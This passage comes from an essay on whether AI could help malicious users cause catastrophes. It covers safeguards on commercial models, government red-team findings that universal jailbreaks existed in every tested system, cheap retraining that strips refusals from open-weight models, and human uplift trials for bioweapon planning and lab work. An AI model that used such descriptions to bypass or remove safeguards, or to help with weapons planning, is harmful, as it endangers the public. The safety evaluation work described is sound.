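In a later edit, however, he changed his mind about the likely outcome. He wrote that the danger seems so obvious that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads, even at some risk. He hopes they would declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits, and use their obedient systems to work out how to build a value-aligned one. If he is right, few malicious people would ever control an AGI, but everyone would depend on the intentions of the groups that did.

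Another commenter thinks value alignment may be easier than Herd supposes, because a system that starts close enough to good values would understand the reasons for them and correct its remaining errors. The commenter still expects order-following systems to appeal to developers and investors, so governments would have to decide which kind to allow. Herd doubts that value alignment can be as easy as making a system follow orders, and argues that even if it were, people would prefer systems aligned with their own wishes.

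Some people who take the danger seriously oppose value alignment. One commenter argued that nobody agrees on which values are correct and that a superintelligence with the wrong ones might be impossible to change. The commenter preferred an intent-aligned system that takes its instructions from something like a United Nations commission. A system that can refuse anyone, including the cultist, can also refuse people who are trying to fix it.

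A simpler proposal was to tell an obedient system to "do the right thing". Herd answered that somebody would have to specify who it should be right for, and that an early AGI wouldn't know whether a drastic act was justified. The proposal also wouldn't stop malicious users, because they would give the system a different order.

Superhuman advice might restrain a president who had misjudged the national interest. A well-designed system would warn its user that an order was likely to end in disaster, and if cooperation offered everyone a better outcome, rival leaders would all hear this from their own systems. But these warnings would not deter a cultist, who wants the disaster and can tell the system to stop objecting.

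The most important reply for misuse is that alignment "isn't sticky". One commenter said that anyone with a copy of an open value-aligned model can easily make it intent-aligned without making it much less capable. Another saw no way to build in a conscience that someone with full control of the hardware and software couldn't remove. If they are right, even fully successful value alignment would protect against malicious users only while those users had to access the system through someone else's servers.

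### Safeguards on current models

Leading commercial models have several protections against requests for help causing a catastrophe. Developers start by training the model itself to refuse. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse certain requests, but doesn't guarantee it will refuse every version of them.

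Some developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Amodei's essay mentions that the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude contains a few absolute prohibitions, one of which covers help with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. No excuse can outweigh an absolute rule, so the cultist gains nothing by claiming to work for a government laboratory. But the model still has to recognise that a request falls under the rule, and it learns to apply the rule through training, which is imperfect.

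Filters are separate software that checks a model's inputs and outputs. *Artificial intelligence*, a September 2026 Financial Times report in the Irish Times, describes software that blocks suspicious queries or substitutes a prepared safe response. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also monitor how accounts behave and vet users who want the most advanced capabilities. Monitoring can reveal a pattern across many conversations that no single question would show.

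Anthropic has also taken a cruder measure, sending most biology and chemistry requests made to its leading model, Fable, to the older Opus 4.8. This limits how much help malicious users can get, without anyone having to identify them, but it also gives honest biologists a weaker assistant.

Several layers of safeguards are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, one harmful request in a thousand gets through. If the same disguises fool all three, one in ten gets through. A filter trained on examples similar to those used to train the model it protects may therefore add less protection than its accuracy suggests.

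### How the safeguards have done in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found at least one "universal jailbreak" in every system it has examined. These jailbreaks override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. AISI's biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic also uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities.

The same tests show that safeguards can improve quickly. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time AISI needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But progress has been uneven, and the institute attributes most of the difference between systems to how much effort and money each company has put into its defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible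 to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

In a more recent result of similar scale, AISI's testers took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The testers share such findings with the companies, which try to fix the problem.

Needing several hours of expert work would probably deter a curious teenager or someone acting on impulse, but it is a small obstacle for an organised group prepared to spend years on an attack. The testers are specialists, and their times don't indicate how long a novice would need or whether account monitoring would detect the attempts first. The more worrying possibility is that one skilled person finds a universal jailbreak and shares it, so that everyone else needs no skill. The harm would depend on how quickly the developer learns of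 it.

Even when a model complies, its answer may not be useful. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed. On sensitive biological questions, it complied less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The biology test measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, so the answers could have been wrong.

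CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved developing working exploits for software flaws, without giving a malicious reason, and it never refused. The model had learned to reject requests that sounded criminal, but it would still do work useful to criminals when the request didn't sound that way. This is partly because security professionals do the same work legitimately, and a model that refused it would be of little use to them.

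### Whether a superintelligence would recognise a malicious user

A more intelligent system should be harder to fool. It could notice inconsistencies in a user's story, remember a revealing question from months earlier, or realise that a series of seemingly innocent requests would together help someone build a weapon. Today's models do these things unreliably, so their failures in tests may be weak evidence of how easily a person could deceive a superintelligence.

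The benefit of more accurate detection could be large because malicious requests are rare. Suppose that a million users ask a system advanced biology questions, and ten of them are planning an attack. If the system flags 99% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 10,000 honest users, and few developers would block that many. If a better system flagged only one honest user in 10,000, it would flag about 100, and the developer could have people check each case.

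However, even a superintelligent system cannot infer a user's intent from a request that contains no evidence of it. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question in the same words and need the same correct answer. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity, told the Financial Times that the information used to create a bioweapon "is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine", as The Irish Times reports. In that case, the system has to refuse both people, help both, or find out who they are by some other means.

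Unlike a chatbot, a superintelligence might be able to design and test the vaccine itself, then give the researcher the finished product while withholding the dangerous knowledge. An attacker posing as a researcher would then receive only a vaccine. This would work only where people want a result more than an explanation, and scientists usually want to check how somebody arrived at a result.

In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) argues that a system doesn't need goals of its own to predict whether an answer or action could harm people. A very good predictor could therefore act as a guardrail for another AI system, rejecting dangerous queries and answers before they reach anyone. He considers the monitors on current commercial systems too weak for this and expects very powerful agents to defeat them eventually. Using the most advanced agents as monitors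 is also dangerous because they might be deceptive.

Such a guardrail would assess a request's likely consequences, so it would not need to infer the user's intentions. This helps with the cultist, whose request would be dangerous whoever made it. With ordinary dual-use research, the predictor could estimate a 0.1% chance of disaster, but somebody would still have to decide whether that was too high. The guardrail also works only on systems whose operators keep it switched on.

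### Open-weight models

The safeguards a developer runs on its own servers work only if users have to go through those servers. But anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run it privately and alter it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that release permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor all use, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. The downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but a person who has the parameters can often undo them easily.

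Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an existing open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents. Esvelt concluded that releasing more capable models would give more people the ability to acquire such agents, however strong the original safeguards were. CAISI treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because its testers only typed requests, without altering the model.

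The malicious user's best option may therefore be to wait for an open model that can do what the leading commercial systems can. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index of general capability, the gap was eight points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025, when it was estimated at about three months.

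In July 2026, AISI published an estimate that covered only cyber capabilities. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It gives less weight to the network result because it has fewer tests of that kind.

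A newer estimate suggests that the cyber gap hasn't kept shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 analysis that places GLM-5.3, then the top open model for cyber, six to seven months behind. This may be partly because closed models improved sharply in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI had warned that its July result was not a prediction of whether open models would match those gains.

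Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, shows that open models have come close to the best closed models but still can't do everything those models can. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed the simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 tests of exploit development, while the best closed models did in about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

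The true lags could be longer or shorter than these estimates. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for as easily, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A measured lag of four months could therefore be closer to eight. But the post also notes that some companies may host open models in a degraded form, which would make the gap look too large. AISI thinks its methods slightly underestimate what open models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

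The cyber estimates do not apply directly to biology, which matters more for a single catastrophic request. AISI rules out drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. Epoch's four-month figure covers general capability, and a model can catch up on mathematics and programming without having learned what a weapon maker would need.

Open models also have real benefits. People can use them without sending private data to a company, adapt them to unusual tasks and study them in ways that closed models don't allow. AISI uses them for some of its own safety research. Defenders use them too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, turned to GLM-5.2 for help when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. These benefits give developers a reason to keep releasing open models, and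 they make a general ban harder to justify while the models aren't known to be capable of helping someone cause a catastrophe.

### Whether unrestricted versions are inevitable

Nielsen thinks that somebody will always build a version without the safeguards, and he calls the alignment of individual systems "intrinsically an unstable situation". He argues that people want AI that discovers truths about nature because they are enormously useful, but some of these truths are dangerous. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to modern electronics and helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nielsen expects militaries, many open-source groups and people who prize the pursuit of truth to reject the limits that consumer products impose.

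He adds that an unrestricted system is easier to build because understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal, while guardrails require agreement about values, which keep changing. Developers can also reuse alignment techniques to make systems that serve quite different intentions. In his view, only an organisation with totalitarian dominance could prevent others from building superintelligences that conflict with its own.

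The record of open models gives him considerable support. Companies have released models only months behind the frontier that assist with offensive cyber work, and altering a model costs far less than training one. One such release is enough to undermine everyone else's safeguards. If ten systems could give catastrophic help and nine of them always refuse, a requester who knows about the tenth will get help every time. The chance of compliance then depends on the least restrictive system that is capable enough, and the average refusal rate across the industry hardly matters.

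Nielsen's point about shifting values is less persuasive for catastrophic requests than for most others. People disagree about whether an AI system should discuss drugs or write pornography, but hardly anyone thinks it should help to kill most of humanity. Even a military that wants an unrestricted adviser has no reason to want a cultist to have one. The serious disagreement is about research that could lead to either a cure or a weapon.

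His argument is also more convincing about whether unrestricted systems will exist than about whether malicious people will be able to use them. A military superintelligence without guardrails might be as inaccessible to the cultist as a nuclear warhead. Training a leading model takes more resources than a lone novice has or most groups could gather, so the cultist needs someone else to publish a capable model, sell access to it carelessly or let somebody steal it. Companies and governments can influence all three. Participants in the discussion of Herd's post suggested banning very capable open-weight models, or developing safeguards that survive attempts to remove them. Neither exists yet in a form that would stop a determined person, but both may still be possible.

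If companies continue to publish open models a few months behind the frontier, refusal by the leading systems mostly delays the cultist. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model could offer the same catastrophic help between May and August that a closed system first became able to give in January, and someone willing to wait would not need to deceive anyone. But the measured lag might not last until systems are that capable. If AI systems were speeding up their own development, systems four months apart could differ greatly in ability, and a government that had seen what the closed system could do would have strong reasons to stop the release of an open equivalent.

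## Whether AI improves harmful plans

A malicious person who finds an AI system that will help still needs a workable plan. To measure how much AI helps with planning, researchers ask volunteers to write plans, some with an AI model and some with only the internet, and experts judge the results. Most of this research concerns biological weapons.

### How a planning trial works

Chan and colleagues trace the subject back to a classroom exercise at MIT, in which chatbots gave students information about possible pandemic pathogens within an hour. The exercise had no comparison group working without chatbots, so it couldn't show whether the students would have found the same information with a search engine.

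Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe one of the largest trials so far, which Amazon ran on an unreleased model. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The 527 participants had little relevant education, and none could have a completed degree in the field. Each wrote a plan while playing an attacker whose background, target and budget the researchers had chosen. Most of the scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties, and the nuclear one involved smuggling material across a border. Participants worked in three groups:

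- One group planned with ordinary internet search on the first day and revised its plans with the model on a second day.
- Another had internet search for one day and never used the model.
- The last had the model from the start, also for one day.

Gupta and colleagues use "generative uplift" for the difference between first-day plans written with and without the model, and "revisionist uplift" for the change in the same people's plans after they revised them with it. Because no group revised its plans without the model, some of any improvement after revision could come from having a second day.

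Four to six experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. This protects against bias from graders who expect AI to help, but they may still be able to guess which writers used it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that people with models wrote longer answers and used more step-by-step lists. A grader might recognise that style as a sign of AI use, or mistake it for competence.

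The scores are forecasts. Experts can disagree widely about them, and nobody can settle the disagreement by experiment. In Amazon's trial, scientists put the average chance of mass casualties from the AI-assisted biological plans at 2.6%, while specialists in terrorism and security put it at 19.6%.

Volunteers also have less time and motivation than a real attacker. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in their written tasks by the hour, with no reward for better answers. Amazon told its graders not to penalise brief notes, because an attacker might have weeks or months to prepare. Written plans also don't test practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a separate test of that skill, with 153 novices working in a laboratory.

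### Absolute and relative uplift

Suppose an attack has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one, given success at the steps before it. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If a model raises the chance at every step to 70%, the overall chance rises to 16.8%.

Now suppose one step is much harder, with a 5% chance of success, and the model doesn't help with it. The same improvement in the other four steps raises the overall chance of success only from 0.3% to 1.2%.

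| | Without the model | With the model | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model improves all five steps | 3.1% | 16.8% | 5.4 times | 13.7 points |
| One step stays at 5% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 3.8 times | 0.9 points |

The ratios look similar, but the absolute gain is about fifteen times smaller when one step stays hard.

An average score can hide a hard step. If experts graded each step by its chance of success and took the mean, the score for the plan with the hard step would rise from 41% to 57%, but the plan would still fail about 99 times in 100. Some studies therefore also count critical failures, meaning errors that would ruin the plan however good the rest of it was.

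Rare successes are also hard to detect. With 100 people in each group, a rise in the success rate from 0.3% to 1.2% would mean roughly one success with the model and probably none without it. Researchers can measure partial progress in small groups, but they then have to guess how it relates to success.

The example also shows why today's results could be a poor guide to how much a superintelligence would help. If a more capable system raised the chance of success on the hard step to 70% as well, overall success would rise about 54-fold, from 0.3% to 16.8%. Several generations of models could produce small absolute gains before one removed the last bottleneck.

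### The trials of 2024 and 2025

The first controlled trials found little evidence that AI improves harmful plans. The research institute RAND assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. Gupta and colleagues give the p-value as 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time. RAND published the result in 2024 but used models from the summer of 2023.

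OpenAI's 2024 trial had 50 experts and 50 students as participants. Some had GPT-4 and the internet, and the others had only the internet. GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement in accuracy, which was not statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons.

Even at the time, these results could not rule out a modest effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the earlier studies had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and that they quickly became outdated as models improved. It calls the overall evidence of real-world uplift mixed.

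Anthropic's trial of 2025 found a much larger difference. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a document describing the models and their safety tests, Anthropic gives these average scores:

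| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 points | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 points | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.53 |

A gain of 38 percentage points is large for any kind of assistance. But every participant's plan had at least one critical failure, so none would have worked as written. The trial is good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans. It doesn't show that anyone's chance of obtaining a weapon rose 2.53 times, because a plan can score 63% and still have no chance of success.

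Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that people using the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, had substantially fewer critical failures than the internet-only group. This is more worrying than their higher scores because it suggests the models helped them avoid some of the errors that would otherwise make a harmful plan fail.

Few developers were running human uplift trials in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the six other developers it covers. One of those six, OpenAI, had run a trial with GPT-4 more than a year earlier.

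### The trials of 2026

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices difficult biology tasks to do on a computer. The tasks came from eight sets, all with both peaceful and harmful uses, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and they mostly did one long task each, either with or without models. Participants working with models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

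Novices with only the internet had an adjusted accuracy of about 5%, compared with just over 17% for those with models. The ratio of these accuracies is about 3.4, so the reported figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is probably a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), as the paper labels its interval. Even with models, novices got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong, partly because several tests gave credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

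Novices using AI models beat human experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. On one test about human pathogens, the novices scored 41% and the experts 31%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the results show what novices can do with a model and plenty of time, not that they have become experts.

The models alone often did better than the people using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, while novices with access to models scored 25%. Some users evidently asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Others trusted bad answers. Even when novices with models were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time.

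Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. The tasks were legitimate research problems with possible harmful uses, so this doesn't show that the same models would have answered an explicit request for a weapon.

Amazon's trial, which had far more participants, gave a less alarming result for biology. Compared with internet search, its model did not materially improve biological plans, whether people were writing or revising them. The nuclear results were similar. For chemical attacks, the model helped people revise the practical parts of their plans, such as avoiding detection, but not the science. It made a clear difference only to radiological plans, which involve spreading radiation without a nuclear explosion. The argument about a single catastrophic request applies poorly to those attacks because they don't spread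 as a disease does.

Amazon's result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's, because the trials used different models, tasks and grading, and Amazon applied a demanding statistical test. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift figures from different kinds of study. The results suggest that some models have helped novices considerably with biological planning and that another did not help measurably.

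### The Beam trial

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial with a different baseline. Beam is an open-weight model, so Reflection wanted to know whether releasing it would add to the help already available from Kimi K3. Twenty people without scientific education had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, ten used Kimi K3, and none worked with only the internet.

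The Kimi group's average score was 6.6 and the Beam group's was 0.4. But eight of the ten people with Kimi and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero, so the median in both groups was zero. One person with Kimi scored 56, about 85% of that group's total, and the other nine averaged about 1.1.

Reflection concludes that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 materially helps novices with biological weapons. The trial cannot support that conclusion, because it had no internet-only group to show what participants would have achieved without AI. It gives weak evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3, and Reflection says the result isn't statistically significant.

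The outlier also deserves more weight than it gets in an average. If one novice in ten could make substantial progress with an open model, many people in a large population of requesters could do the same. But one case in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to over 40%, and the person might have been unusually knowledgeable or lucky. A sensible next step would be to test many more people and examine how the successful ones used the model.

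The same technical report shows that a model can do very well on a knowledge test even when most novices who use it plan badly. Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, the highest of the 13 models tested and nearly twice the 31% reference score for human experts. Yet nine out of ten novices who used it produced a plan that scored zero.

### How developers turn results into decisions

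A developer has to decide how much uplift is too much. Gupta and colleagues propose a numerical test for "material" uplift. Their framework counts uplift as material if at least one measure of plan quality meets both of these conditions:

- The improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level, after correction for multiple comparisons.
- The improvement is at least 10% of the measure's range, such as 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

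Both conditions must hold for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. This requirement guards against false alarms, but it could miss a real danger, such as a model that turns complete beginners into competent planners but adds little to existing plans.

The framework's criteria also include whether the model gives expert-level instruction and whether the resulting plans are likely enough to succeed. In Amazon's trial, experts rated at least 19% of the AI-assisted plans in every field as expert-level, even in fields where the model gave no material uplift. A model can therefore give expert-level instruction without measurably improving the plans.

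The test of likely success is based on past plots, so it is stricter for some weapons than for others. A biological plan needed at least a 26% estimated chance of reaching release, while a radiological plan needed only 7%, because a smaller share of known radiological plots got that far. Only radiological plans passed every part of the framework. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its filters. Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer exceeded the thresholds, but they give no figures for the retest.

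For its 2025 trial, Anthropic considered a ratio of 2.8 or less acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4, and no model could have reached the upper limit by that measure. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it close enough to the limit that, together with other test results, the company could not rule out a dangerous level of capability. It released the model with stronger safeguards. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of this step as "precautionary and provisional".

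Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. As *CB Threat Models* summarises it, a model reaches this level if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2** concerns new weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must now be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The previous wording referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet.

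Like CB-1, OpenAI's High level for biology concerns help for "novice actors". In the versions that Gupta and colleagues compared, neither company's rules specified how reliably the help must lead to a working weapon.

*CB Threat Models* reports that Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to have probably crossed CB-1. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company treated the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with the same protections as Claude Opus 5. This decision about safeguards doesn't require proof that the model would enable a novice to build a weapon.

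In its latest CB-2 determination, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, finds that this conclusion rests mostly on sessions in which people probed the model and judged its strategic thinking, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the same underlying model is available to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with additional safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks.

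In all these cases, the developers chose the thresholds and decided whether their own models had crossed them. Outsiders contributed to some of the evidence. Deloitte graded Anthropic's 2025 trial, and the consultancy Nemesys Insights worked on both Amazon's trial and Reflection's. Reflection also cites outside evaluations for its rating of Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which means no material increase over comparable open models. The only public evidence for Amazon's successful retest is the company's own statement.

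Independent checking is most needed when a developer declares a model safe. Treating a model as CB-1 costs Anthropic money and annoys some customers, so the company has little reason to exaggerate the danger, except perhaps to advertise the model's power. A finding that a model is below CB-2 or poses "Limited" risk makes release easier. Publishing all the evidence could help attackers, but developers could show it to independent evaluators and let them publish their own verdicts. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it shared its complete assessments with outside testing partners, but sharing them doesn't give those partners the final decision.

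### Whether the information is already public

Sceptics reasonably ask what AI offers beyond a search engine, because scientific papers, textbooks and protocols are available online and much of AI models' knowledge comes from them.

Public availability of information doesn't always make AI redundant. Anthropic argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website can't help when someone gets stuck. The trials test more directly whether AI adds anything, because the comparison groups in all of them except Reflection's could use the internet. RAND and OpenAI found roughly no benefit from older models, and Amazon found roughly none for biology. But Anthropic's participants and the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues did considerably better with models.

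For one task in that study, a long virology problem, both groups received the key scientific paper. Participants with models did no better than those without, scoring 53% against 58%. Zhang and colleagues think that providing the paper removed the need to search for it. If so, models may have helped on other tasks mainly by finding the right source and identifying it as important. Novices were not finding this information on their own, although the sceptic would be correct that it was public.

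These results come from a single task, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. The study also found signs of a different benefit. When participants used models, their answers showed more correction of major errors, but no significant change in independent research or explanation. Correcting a mistake requires applying information to a particular piece of work, which a search engine doesn't do. The estimated increase is very uncertain, ranging from about 6 to 67 percentage points.

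The objection is strongest when the weapon is well documented and the user already knows how to read the literature. It is weaker for novices, who may not know what to search for or which of two conflicting sources to believe. It does not apply to the central worry about a superintelligence, that the system could work out something nobody has published. A trial based on known weapons cannot measure how much such a discovery would help.

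## Whether a plan can be carried out in a laboratory

Someone with a sound plan for a biological weapon still has to do the laboratory work. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A written guide can explain how to plaster a wall, but a beginner's first wall will still be lumpy. If making a weapon takes skills of this kind, a person could follow an AI system's flawless instructions and still fail.

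### The tacit-knowledge argument

Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. She argues that delicate procedures rely on muscle memory and the senses, and that people develop both through hands-on teaching. Her later essay, *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, accepts that AI helps with research and planning but says that most of the later steps are physical. A project that needs seven steps to work, each with a 50% chance, has less than a 1% chance of succeeding.

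That calculation treats every failure as final. Someone who could try each step three times, with a 50% chance each time, would complete all seven about 39% of the time. This improvement depends on noticing that a step has failed and working out why, which Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes as an essential skill that a textbook alone cannot teach. Repeated attempts also use up materials and time, and they give other people more chances to notice the work.

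Some researchers think the barrier is lower than it looks. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already eroded parts of tacit knowledge. Online video, for example, lets a beginner watch an expert's hands. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis which contends that others overstate the barrier, and which found that current models can accurately guide a user through reconstructing a live virus. However, finding out whether people can use that guidance requires testing them in a laboratory.

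### The 2025 laboratory trial

The largest test of this kind is the randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Hong and colleagues ran from June to August 2025 and published in February 2026. Most of them work at Active Site, a research nonprofit. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Four-fifths were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects.

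The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the developers' safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before the assignment, and then 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

Participants received safety training but no scientific instruction. They had a goal for each task and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, and they had to work out the rest. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

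The five tasks represented parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, because the virus could not be built if any one of them failed.

| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
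| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

Four people with models and five without them succeeded on the main outcome. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, although the difference for growing cells comes close (P = 0.059). People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

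The results for partial progress were more consistent. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and each step except the final one of assembling DNA was completed by a larger share of the group with models than of the other group. The models seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them, but not to have helped many more people finish within eight weeks.

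The researchers combined the results of the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The most likely effect is a modest benefit, but a moderate harm or a large benefit is also possible. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

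The 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions counted as failures. Among the 128 who stayed, 80% of those with models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference. This comparison is less reliable because it leaves people out after random assignment. But a real attacker would presumably be at least as persistent as the volunteers who stayed, so the comparison may better reflect a real attack.

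### Why the null result excludes little

The trial was designed for much higher success rates. Its planners assumed that about 19% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters, asked separately, predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, so one or two lucky participants could decide which group did better, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out. Two more successes in the group with AI would have reversed the result.

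If AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time. The results are compatible with anything from AI making success about a quarter as likely to AI making it more than two and a half times as likely.

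The trial does, however, show that the forecasters were wrong about how many people would succeed with these models. If 27% of novices could complete the core tasks with AI, about 21 of the 77 in the trial's AI group should have done so, but only four did. The forecasters may still have been right that AI roughly doubles the chance of success, because the trial's results are consistent with that ratio.

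The low absolute rate is the more reassuring of the two findings for an estimate of catastrophic risk. But the trial was easier than making a weapon in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a laboratory, equipment and materials provided, some of the work was simplified, and nobody had to join the tasks into one continuous project. On the other hand, they had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study at home, while a determined person could take years.

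### How much of the failure was bad advice

The results for individual tasks fit the tacit-knowledge argument poorly. Growing cells requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices grew cells without AI. They did much worse at assembling DNA. That task began with choosing the right pieces, which they could do entirely on a computer, and Hong and colleagues found that the models often got this step wrong.

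*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis of this task by SecureBio and RAND, based on the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these as choosing correctly. But many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 33 were using the right materials, 29 of those were also using the right method, and 12 succeeded.

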